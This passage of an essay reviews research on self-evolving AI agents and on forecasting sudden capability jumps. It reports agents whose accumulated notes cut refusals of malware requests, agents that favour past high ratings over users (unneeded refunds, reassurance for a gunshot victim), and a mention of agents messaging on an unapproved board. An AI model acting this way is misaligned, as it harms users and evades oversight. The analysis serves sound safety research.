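In many systems only the memory M changes. For a new task x, the software looks up relevant notes M(x) and puts them in the prompt. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write the result as

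y = π([x; M(x)])

where π is the model and its weights stay fixed. The same request can therefore get a different answer when the notes are different. A log that only engineers read is a passive store. Once the software puts log entries into the prompt, they influence the agent's next action, and that action produces the next entry. A self-optimising Hopfield network has a similar loop, since it learns from states that its earlier learning helped to produce.

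The text that steers an agent can also come from other agents. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on a board that nobody had approved.

### Notes on fixing bugs, requests for malware

Shao and colleagues define misevolution as self-evolution that goes in an unintended direction and leads to undesirable or harmful results. One of their clearest cases began with a coding agent writing harmless notes. The agent, built on the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on 50 real software problems for three rounds and recorded strategies it drew from its attempts. The share of problems it solved rose from 46% to 60%.

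The researchers then gave the model 160 requests for malicious code, such as viruses and ransomware, with and without the notes in its prompt. The notes cut its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the rate of successful attacks from 0.6% to 20.6%, with no change to the weights. The table gives these results as numbers of requests. Its last column shows the results when the prompt told the model to treat the notes as reference only and to decide independently.

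| Outcome | No notes | Notes | Notes "for reference only" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 159 | 87 | 107 |
| Successful attack | 1 | 33 | 21 |
| Neither | 0 | 40 | 32 |

The model refused 72 fewer requests, but only 32 more attacks succeeded, because much of the code it now agreed to write did not count as a successful attack. A developer who tested the model and the notes separately would have found nothing wrong with either.

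However, the two prompts differed in more than the notes. Without notes, the prompt described the model only as a helpful coding assistant. With notes, it also instructed the model to learn from "successful" tasks and apply their strategies to the current one. That instruction may have caused some of the lost refusals. The partial recovery in the last column also suggests that the wording around the notes matters. The warning did not reduce performance, since the agent still solved 60% of the software problems.

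### Repeating what scored well

A memory can also record how well each action scored. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model examples of past successes and failures, followed by a new request. In one, a customer only asks about the exchange policy, but the memory shows that refunds have earned the best ratings, and the agent issues a refund. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot.

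These counts come from one run, and a language model judged which responses were unsafe. Human judges disagreed with the language model's judgements on at most two of the 40 cases for each model tested.

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | Total of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
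| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |

Shao and colleagues write that leading models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro put past success above the interests of users or companies in more than 60% of cases. In this run, the three models together did so in 76 of 120 cases (63%), but GPT-5 did so in only 35% of its cases.

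The models did best in finance, and Shao and colleagues suggest that high stakes are more likely to trigger a model's safety training. Claude Sonnet 4 told the user with the gunshot wound to call emergency services at once, although its memory contained poor ratings for that advice. It reasoned that those ratings probably came from people who hadn't needed an emergency room.

Without a memory, none of the models gave an unsafe response. This control may be weaker than it looks, because the judge was told to decide whether memory had led the agent to an inappropriate decision. If the researchers used the same instructions for the control, an agent with no memory would almost certainly pass. Still, it is plausible that few models would respond with a refund when asked about exchanges unless something in the prompt encouraged it.

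A bigger problem is that the service prompt defined a successful interaction as one with a satisfaction score of at least 90 and offered the memory as a guide to decisions, so the models were largely following instructions. The memory added information about which actions earned high scores. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, it could reveal a hidden incentive to a model that was no longer being trained. The average rate of unsafe responses fell from 71.8% to 51.4% when the models were told to use memories for reference only.

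In a longer test, a customer-service agent built up its own memory over 100 simulated conversations. Its answers to ten test queries stayed about as safe until round 60, when they suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, some time after round 50 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. By contrast, *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for this kind of drift, attributes unsafe habits to the accumulation of similar memories under biased feedback rather than to isolated errors. One simulated run with ten test queries can't show which pattern is more common.

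### New weights, tools and workflows

Shao and colleagues also studied models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems, solves them and learns from the results, while a Python interpreter checks the answers. As training went on, the models gave fewer safe responses to harmful requests, although the problems they set themselves contained nothing harmful.

After self-training, 63.5% of responses from one model with 7 billion parameters were safe. When the researchers instead used ordinary training to teach the original model the correct solutions that self-training had produced, only 52.25% were safe. They take this as a sign that the pressure to optimise is a main cause of the loss of safety. But both methods optimise the model on harmless coding problems, and ordinary training reduced safety more. Qi and colleagues had earlier found that ordinary further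 training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety. The loss of safety may therefore have little to do with the model choosing its own problems.

The tool experiments used pairs of similar tasks. In the first, an agent might write a tool to unpack an archive. In the second, it might receive an archive built to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Across eight models, agents handled 56% to 76% of the second tasks unsafely. About half of these failures came from a flaw in the tool, and the rest from how the agent used it. Models also write insecure code when they start from scratch, so these figures don't show how much of the risk comes from saving and reusing tools.

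Agents were even worse at vetting other people's tools. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked six models to turn the copies into tools. The model that refused most often, Qwen3-235B, did so 7.3% of the time. Its refusal rate rose to 69% when the prompt included an instruction to assess safety first, so it could detect many of the problems but rarely checked for them without that instruction.

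An automatic search improved an agent's procedure for writing code, and the best version it found generated three answers and then selected one. The agent's accuracy on programming problems rose from 81.6% to 93.3%, while its refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Shao and colleagues noticed that the selection step tended to pick detailed answers, even when they were harmful. If it always passes over a refusal when another answer is available, the agent refuses only when all three attempts do. If each attempt independently refuses 36.3% of the time, all three refuse 0.363³, or about 4.8%, of the time. Attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, so the close match may be partly luck. But the calculation shows that refusals can nearly disappear from a system without the model becoming any more willing to write malware.

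### New aims, or fewer refusals?

Notes could reduce refusals by giving an agent a new aim, or merely by filling up the prompt so that the model's safety training has less influence on the answer. Shao and colleagues did not compare their notes with other text of the same length, but Zhao and colleagues did.

The tests covered seven models, each on two sets of web tasks and one set of household tasks. The agents saved notes only from harmless tasks. In all 21 combinations of model and test set, they then carried out a larger share of harmful requests than before, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points. These increases are much smaller than the change in Shao's coding agent, but more consistent than chance would explain.

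To test the effect of length, Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with longer system instructions. On one set of web tasks, GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful requests without notes, 51% with notes and 38% with the longer instructions. The other four models in this comparison showed the same pattern. Retrieving more notes at a time also made GPT-4o less safe. So the content of the notes matters, although the comparison doesn't isolate length completely, since the extra detail in the system instructions might make a model more careful.

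Making a prompt much longer can by itself raise or lower a model's refusal rate. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, padded prompts with up to 200,000 random tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 40% or less. Compressing the context can also reduce refusals. In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026), Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 99% of harmful requests when it received them normally and 77% when another network had compressed the context. An agent that compresses its history to save space might therefore refuse fewer harmful requests, whatever its notes contain.

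Zhao and colleagues also examined cases where notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Usually the notes had supplied a procedure, such as opening something and then placing an object inside it, and the agent applied it to a harmful request. But in 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the notes had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output. Those agents had apparently been safe before only because they couldn't complete the task, so the notes didn't replace a refusal.

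The best explanation for most of these results is that examples of completed tasks make a model more likely to complete the next one. None of the experiments shows that an agent acquired a new aim. Researchers could test for one by telling the customer-service agent that the company no longer records ratings. If the agent was pursuing high ratings, it should stop giving unnecessary refunds, but if it was only repeating a pattern from its notes, it would probably continue.

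Whether or not the agents acquired a new aim, these experiments are some of the most direct evidence for premise 2, because changing only the stored contents altered the behaviour of a finished model. They support premise 3 less strongly. An agent that writes malware after learning to fix bugs has changed in a way that matters to its users, but the model could already write malware, and the notes changed how often it agreed to do so.

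If the problem is a habit of completing tasks, adding examples of refusals to the memory should help. Zhao and colleagues found that this reduced unsafe actions, but the agents also refused harmless requests.

### Code that edits itself

An agent also has a harness, the ordinary program that passes messages to the model, runs the model's commands and keeps track of the agent's work. The idea of a program that rewrites itself is much older than language models. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code when it can prove that the change will help.

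The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, tests changes instead of proving that they help. According to *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the Darwin machine keeps an archive of versions of a coding agent. It repeatedly selects a version, shows it the record of a task it failed, and lets it edit its own code. The new version then attempts a set of tasks and joins the archive, where it can become the parent of further versions. HyperAgents, a system from 2026, also lets the agent edit the procedure that produces the edits.

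A simple model from Liu and colleagues helps to explain why many edits might miss. An agent has L parts, of which d are faulty, and a task succeeds only if the k parts it needs all work. If tasks need parts at random, the chance of success is

((L − d)/L)ᵏ

If an agent has 100 parts, 10 of them faulty, and each task needs 5 parts, the chance that a task succeeds is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. When a task fails, the agent knows only that at least one of the five parts is faulty. If exactly one is, editing one of the five at random has a one in five chance of changing the faulty part, and otherwise may break a part that works. If a second task fails because of the same fault, and the two tasks share only two parts, an edit to one of those two has a one in two chance. The Mendel version therefore lets an agent compare several of its own failures, or compare its attempt with one by an agent from another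 branch of the archive.

Liu and colleagues report that this process raised the score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on a programming benchmark from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing the model's weights. The edited code also worked with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 96.9%. These scores are for versions selected by a search, so they give little indication of how many edits failed. Zhou and colleagues warn that if researchers use the same or related tasks to suggest edits, choose among them and report the results, an agent that has adapted to the test can appear to have improved in general.

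That warning applies to *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which rewrites the harness of an assistant already in use. It edits code because better notes can't repair a program that sends a message to the wrong place or runs steps in the wrong order. Cai and colleagues describe one case, in which the assistant was OpenClaw, running on DeepSeek V3.2, and the failures came from two auditing tasks, each in Chinese and English. The assistant often gave incomplete answers because it combined several lookups into one command and then mixed up the results.

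MOSS found the cause, planned a repair, reviewed the plan, changed the code and tested the new version. The change added 177 lines and removed one, across three files. It blocked the combined commands and added a hint for reading results that cover several items. The average score rose from 0.25 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.75 is a pass. But these were the same four tasks MOSS had set out to fix, and only one passed in all three trials. One successful cycle is also too little to tell how often such repairs fail. MOSS edits itself only in a loose sense, because a separate coding program, such as Claude Code, writes the changes.

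MOSS normally asks the user to approve a new version before installing it, though Cai and colleagues automated this step for their experiment. It then monitors the new version for up to 90 seconds and restores the old one if it isn't running properly. These checks would catch a crash but not an assistant that had stopped refusing harmful requests.

*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) proposes stricter checks for memories. The agent would try to refute each new lesson before keeping it, and check that it could still do the tasks it had already solved. The protection this gives depends on what the tests cover. The notes that made Shao's coding agent more willing to write malware also helped it solve more software problems, so they would have passed a test limited to those problems.

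## Whether the transitions can be predicted

Tests on a rewritten agent or a retrained model detect a change only after it has happened, and under premise 4 nobody can reliably forecast one. A forecaster might want to know whether a new behaviour will appear, which behaviour, when, and whether anything measurable will change beforehand as a warning. Knowing one of these may not help with the others. For example, geologists can say that a particular fault will slip again, but not in which year or whether there will be a warning.

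### Jumps that come from the scoring

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sudden jumps in earlier reports came from the way researchers scored the models. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all ten of its tokens are right, and the model gets each token right with the same probability, independently of the rest. The score is then that probability to the power of ten:

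| Accuracy per token | Whole answers correct | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The loss per token (the negative logarithm of the first column) falls mostly before the score reaches 0.35. The score then climbs from 0.35 to 0.90 while the loss falls by only another 0.1. A researcher who tested three models of increasing size and looked only at the score would think the ability had appeared suddenly.

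If this is all that happens, forecasters can extend the smooth curve and calculate the score from it. But when answers are long, a small error in forecasting the curve produces a large error in the score. For answers of 100 tokens, someone who forecasts a per-token accuracy of 0.97 when the true figure is 0.99 will expect 5% of answers to be right instead of 37%.

A smooth measure can also rise long before the model can do the task. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained small transformers on eight tasks, such as sorting and multiplication. The log-probability of the right answer reached the midpoint of its range 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy reached 50%. At that earlier point, accuracy was typically 0 to 15%.

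Barez and colleagues accept that scoring explains some of the reported jumps, but not all. Other researchers have since found sharp changes in continuous measures, in the loss on single examples and in the internals of networks during a single run. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) also cites a finding by Schaeffer and his co-authors that 8% of the datasets with pronounced jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, remained emergent.

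### Runs that differ only by chance

Most scaling curves show one training run per model size, so a jump between two sizes may be due as much to chance as to size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, changing only the random seed, which affects things like the initial weights. They then tested the models on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't.

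Averaging across runs can hide a jump in the typical score. If 30 of 100 runs score 90% and the other 70 score zero, the average is 27%, a score no run got. If 60 runs score 90% at the next model size, the average rises to 54%, while the typical score goes from zero to 90%. The addition models behaved similarly. Their most common score jumped at a certain size, but the average and the share of runs scoring above 20% rose more gradually.

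The one real threshold was at three layers. No run with fewer layers succeeded, and at three a group of successful runs abruptly appeared, although most runs didn't succeed until the models had considerably more layers. When Zhao, Qin and colleagues varied the number of attention heads per layer instead, the threshold was two. The separate groups of successful and unsuccessful runs remained when they scored each answer by the loss on its worst token. That measure is continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring can't have created the groups.

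The researchers then looked for the same pattern in a larger model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Training it from scratch many times would have cost too much, so they made 80 versions by resetting its final attention layer and its output layer to random values. They trained each version further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mix, most versions scored near zero. At 10%, one group scored near zero and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 scored at least about 25%.

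However, guessing among four options also scores 25%, so the groups differ mainly in whether they learned to answer in the required format. Versions that share nearly all of their original weights are also a poor substitute for independent training runs. Most important for forecasting, the ordinary training loss formed a single smooth group across 80 seeds, with no sign that the runs had split.

In a grammar experiment in the same paper, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct English rule, which depends on sentence structure, and a shortcut based on word order. For example, a shortcut such as moving the first auxiliary verb would turn "My unicorn that doesn't sing does move" into "Doesn't my unicorn that sing does move?" On sentences where the two rules give different answers, most six-layer models scored 100% but some scored 0%, although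 all had the same design and mix of data. Someone could have correctly predicted that a six-layer model would settle on a consistent rule without knowing which one.

So it may be possible to forecast the share of runs that will learn a given ability. This is less useful to a company that can afford only one large run, because with a 60% chance of success it still can't know whether that run will succeed. The timing varies too, as Baherwani and colleagues found with copying in the Pythia models. Barez and colleagues describe a broader study by van der Wal and co-authors in which abilities generally emerged at similar stages from run to run, although some runs differed substantially.

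### How small jumps add up to a smooth curve

Developers can forecast a large model's overall loss quite well from smaller models. Abilities can still arrive suddenly, because many small steps can add up to a smooth total. Barez and colleagues point to the quantisation model of Michaud and co-authors, in which a network learns many separate skills, each possibly in one jump. Some of these skills are needed more often in the data than others.

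A simple version shows how this works. Suppose skill number k is needed for a share of the text proportional to 1/k², and the network learns a skill once it has met it a fixed number of times. Skill k then takes k² times as long to learn as skill 1. After a time t, measured in units of the time the first skill takes, the network has learned about √t skills. The loss still to be removed is proportional to

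Σ 1/k² over the skills not yet learned ≈ 1/√t

This curve falls smoothly, although each skill is learned in a single step. Learning the hundredth skill removes only about 1% of what remains, too little to notice in the total.

A developer with a good forecast of the loss can therefore estimate how much a model will have learned, but not what it will have learned. Researchers can find the individual jumps by plotting the loss separately for each kind of example, but to do this in advance they would need to know which examples to watch. Conversely, Barez and colleagues cite experiments by Singh and co-authors in which many attention heads slowly developed copying behaviour, and only their combined effect looked sudden.

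### A jump with two competing minima

Physicists distinguish two ways a system can change in kind at a critical value. In a first-order transition, the system changes abruptly, as water does when it boils. In a second-order transition, the new behaviour starts at zero and grows, as magnetism does in iron cooled below its critical temperature. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Phase Transitions in Attention* which kind occurs when an attention head learns to copy.

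The network has a single layer and reads a sequence of random symbols. At each position it has to output the symbol from the position before, and at the first position it has to output the last symbol, so B D A C becomes C B D A. The previous-token head, which is the first half of an induction head, performs this same task.

The task treats all positions alike, so Lavie and colleagues could reduce the whole attention pattern to two numbers, which physicists call order parameters. The first is the amount of uniform attention, which goes equally to every position. Uniform attention gives the network the frequency of each symbol in the sequence, which helps a little with guessing. The second is the amount of copying attention, which goes only to the previous position and supplies the answer.

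The proportions in standard (softmax) attention add up to 1, so more copying means less uniform attention. With 25 positions and a copying share s, each position receives (1 − s)/25 and the previous one receives an extra s. At s = 0, every position gets 4%. At s = 0.5, the previous position gets 52% and each of the others gets 2%.

Lavie and colleagues derived a function that combines two influences on s, namely the training data and a built-in preference for small weights. It resembles the energy of a memory network in that the value of s with the lowest total wins. A simplified version for 25 positions is

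S(s) = [ln((1 + 24s)/(1 − s))]² − D × (s + 0.04)²/(s² + 1.04)

The first part is a cost. The fraction in the logarithm is the previous position's proportion divided by that of any other position, and the network needs large weights to make this ratio large. The second part is the benefit of fitting the data, where D stands for the amount of data. (The constants here are only for illustration, and a noise term that shrinks with more data in the full formula stays fixed.)

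| Copying share s | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S when D = 40 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| S when D = 50 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.7 | −1.4 | 0.3 |

With 40 units of data there are two valleys, and the one at almost zero copying is lower, but by 50 units the valley near s = 0.65 is lower. The two are equally deep at about 46 units, where a little more data moves the best copying share from almost zero to about 0.6. The transition is first-order because no value in between is ever the best. In the networks Lavie and colleagues trained, the jump came near 300 training examples, and the loss dropped abruptly at the same point.

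Linear attention lacks the rule that proportions add up to 1, so both order parameters can start at zero. For the amount of uniform attention u, the function near the start has the shape

S(u) = au² + u⁴

where a falls as the amount of data grows. As long as a is positive, the minimum is at u = 0. At a = −0.02 it has moved to 0.1 (or −0.1), and at a = −0.08 to 0.2. Uniform attention therefore grows continuously from zero, in a second-order transition. Lavie and colleagues put its onset at about 23 examples in their theory and about 100 in their experiments. Copying takes over gradually later, from roughly 320 examples on.

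### Without warning, but not without a date

Close to a second-order transition, the valley is almost flat, so the order parameter fluctuates more and more, and an observer could measure this as a warning. Lavie and colleagues say that the first-order transition has no such precursor, and they call the onset of copying in softmax attention "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities".

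That goes further than their results, because the same paper gives a formula for when the jump happens. For long sequences of length L, the number of examples needed grows roughly as L × (ln L)². By that rule, going from 25 positions to 50 would roughly triple the number. The formula matched trained networks over a range of sequence lengths and vocabulary sizes, so someone who has it can predict the transition without any warning sign. The landscape also changes before the jump. The second valley already exists at D = 40, although a network in the first valley shows no sign of it.

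The finding that there is no precursor also applies only to the amount of data, because each network was trained to the end on its own fixed number of examples. A network trained on somewhat fewer than 300 examples showed no sign of what a few more would do. This doesn't rule out a precursor that appears part-way through a single training run.

The derivation also assumes a very wide layer and strong noise, and the trainers supplied the right output at every position. The symbols were random and equally common. Lavie and colleagues leave two-layer induction heads and natural language for later work. Large language models mostly use softmax attention, so the result is only a reason to take seriously the possibility of jumps that come without warning.

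### Signals from inside the network

A network's internals might show that a transition is coming even when its behaviour does not. A progress measure is a number, computed from those internals, that changes gradually while a mechanism forms. The best-known examples are the ones Nanda and colleagues computed for the network that learned to add, but these relied on frequencies found in the finished network. Pham also looked back over models that had finished training to identify spurious images as a sign that a diffusion model is about to generalise.

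Other measures can be computed without knowing the mechanism. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) uses one that tests whether the order of two training steps matters. Suppose one batch of data pulls a weight halfway towards 0 and another pulls it halfway towards 1. A weight that starts at 0.4 ends at 0.6 if the first batch is applied first, and at 0.35 if the second is. The measure is the gap between these two results, adjusted for the size of the steps. The gap would be zero on a loss landscape with no curvature.

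Xu tracked this gap on two tasks that produce grokking. In one, transformers translated commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and in the other they tracked how deeply brackets were nested. The gap rose sharply before grokking in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked on commands and in all 15 that grokked on brackets. For the commands, the lead time fitted the curve

lead = 0.149 × (grokking step)^1.18

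For a network that groks at step 10,000, this is a lead of about 7,800 steps. Xu also found that artificially enlarging the gap made grokking happen about 32% sooner on commands and 50% sooner on brackets, so the measure probably has some connection with the cause.

The measure rises well before grokking, but the timing of that rise alone gives a poor estimate of when grokking will happen. Taken literally, the fitted curve puts the rise at about step 1,400 both for a network that groks at step 4,300 and for one that groks at step 30,000. The experimenter would know the learning rate, which accounts for much of the difference, but would still need earlier runs at that rate. The measure also doesn't reliably predict whether a network will grok at all. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports that the measure also grows in runs that never generalise.

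Billa's study measured how many dimensions a network's internal representations effectively occupy. Two equally strong dimensions count as 2, while two with a 90% to 10% split in strength count as about 1.4. In all eight tasks, this number fell sharply early in training and then recovered. On addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication, the lowest point always came before the model learned the task. On easy tasks there was no gap between this low point and learning. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, the gap was about 49,000 training steps on a 26-question test of logical deduction, and there was none on easier tests.

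The signal's perfect record on hard tasks is weaker evidence than it seems. The sharp fall came in the first 200 to 1,000 steps for every task, but the models took thousands of steps to learn the hard ones, so almost any event early in training would have preceded the learning. The models also learned 142 of the 144 combinations of task, difficulty and size, which left only two failures on which the signal could have given a false alarm.

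Researchers use the local learning coefficient, a more theoretical measure, to estimate a network's effective complexity. It describes how quickly the region of nearby weight settings with almost equally good loss shrinks as the allowed difference in loss gets smaller. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses plateaus in this measure to divide training into stages, but calculates it from saved checkpoints. Billa found that it changed at the same time as behaviour, not before. Barez and colleagues write that nobody has yet shown it predicting a transition.

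They object that in nearly all the evidence for early warnings, researchers knew when the transition had happened before looking for a signal. In *Feature Lottery?* (2026), for instance, a signal in an image network departed from its normal course about eight epochs (passes through the data) before accuracy did. But the paper acknowledges that this result comes from one seed per condition and that the thresholds were set afterwards.

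### Forecasts from weaker models

Another approach is to make a weaker model show the ability early. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) did this by training existing models further on a particular task, such as school mathematics problems. The ability then appeared in weaker models, and with more of this training it appeared in weaker models still. The researchers fitted a curve, which they call an emergence law, to this shift and used it to estimate when a model would show the ability with no extra training.

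This method can make a prediction even when every available model still performs at chance and there is no trend to extrapolate. According to Barez and colleagues, it can predict whether an ability will have emerged in models trained with up to four times as much computing power, which is useful but not far ahead. The forecaster also has to choose the task in advance and have examples of it to train on.

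Barez and colleagues also describe two forecasts of harmful behaviour. In the first, Jones and co-authors used the highest probabilities of a harmful response in a small sample of queries to estimate the risk across up to a thousand times as many. This helps with behaviour too rare to appear in testing, but it applies to a model that has finished training, so it doesn't predict changes during training. In the second, Abahana and co-authors used measurements taken during training to predict whether a model would later raise its reward at the expense of real quality. When a randomly chosen case where this later happened is compared with one where it didn't, the method gives the first a higher risk score 82% of the time, which is much better than the 50% expected by chance but far from reliable.

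### Forecasts fixed before the runs

At least one researcher claims to have predicted a transition before anyone had seen it. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained two-layer transformers on an artificial language and forecast when each would acquire induction heads. The warning sign was that a first-layer head began to attend noticeably to the previous token. In the first 30 runs, which differed only in their seeds, the ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, typically 975 steps after the warning sign.

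Howe then fixed a rule that the ability would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm, and tried it on new runs:

| Change from the first runs | Forecasts that came true |
|---|---|
| Wider network, less repetition in the data | 10 of 10 |
| A different artificial language | 9 of 10 |

The rule gave no false alarms in these tests, including six runs where Howe had made the ability impossible to learn, for instance by removing all repetition from the data. A forecast based on the training loss ranked the runs by date equally well, but typically gave only 50 steps' notice.

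Howe also looked for conditions that would make the rule fail. In a language where attending to the previous token was useful in its own right, the alarm went off in all ten runs that could never acquire the ability. Also requiring an early improvement in copying removed these false alarms. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay after the alarm, so a prediction based on a fixed interval would have been wrong.

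Howe therefore replaced the fixed interval with a multiple. Under the new rule, the ability should appear at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm, and it did in five out of five runs at a new learning rate. But this forecast is much less precise. After an alarm at step 5,400, it gives a range of about 1,350 steps, compared with 300 under the original rule. That is not much narrower than the span of 1,750 steps within which the ability appeared in all of the first 30 runs.

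This is weak evidence by the usual standards. Howe worked alone, tested only one ability in small networks, and recorded the predictions only in a personal public repository. An earlier part of the same paper shows that other early signals can mislead. One measure seemed to give 34,200 steps' notice of grokking, but on fresh runs it raised false alarms and turned out to be detecting mostly the experimenter's own interventions.

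Still, the result shows that at least one abrupt transition can be predicted to some extent. Aoyama and Wilcox had already predicted when induction heads form from the batch size, the context length and simple statistics of the text, without looking inside the network. Howe's measurements on five series of public Pythia models agree with this, since all five acquired the ability after about 2.1 billion tokens. Aoyama and Wilcox's method predicts the same timing for every run with the same settings, whereas Howe's can distinguish between those runs.

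Howe's success is also compatible with Lavie and colleagues' result. Howe's warning sign is the formation of a previous-token head, and Lavie and colleagues say that this kind of copying begins abruptly, without a precursor. When an ability has two parts, the formation of the first can warn that the whole ability is coming, but it doesn't help predict the first part.

Howe lists what would stop a company from doing the same with a frontier model. The company would have one training run instead of 30, and no comparison runs in which the ability couldn't form. For most abilities that worry people, nobody knows of an internal change that reliably comes first. The forecaster must also name the ability before looking for its precursor, so the method can't predict a behaviour nobody has thought of.
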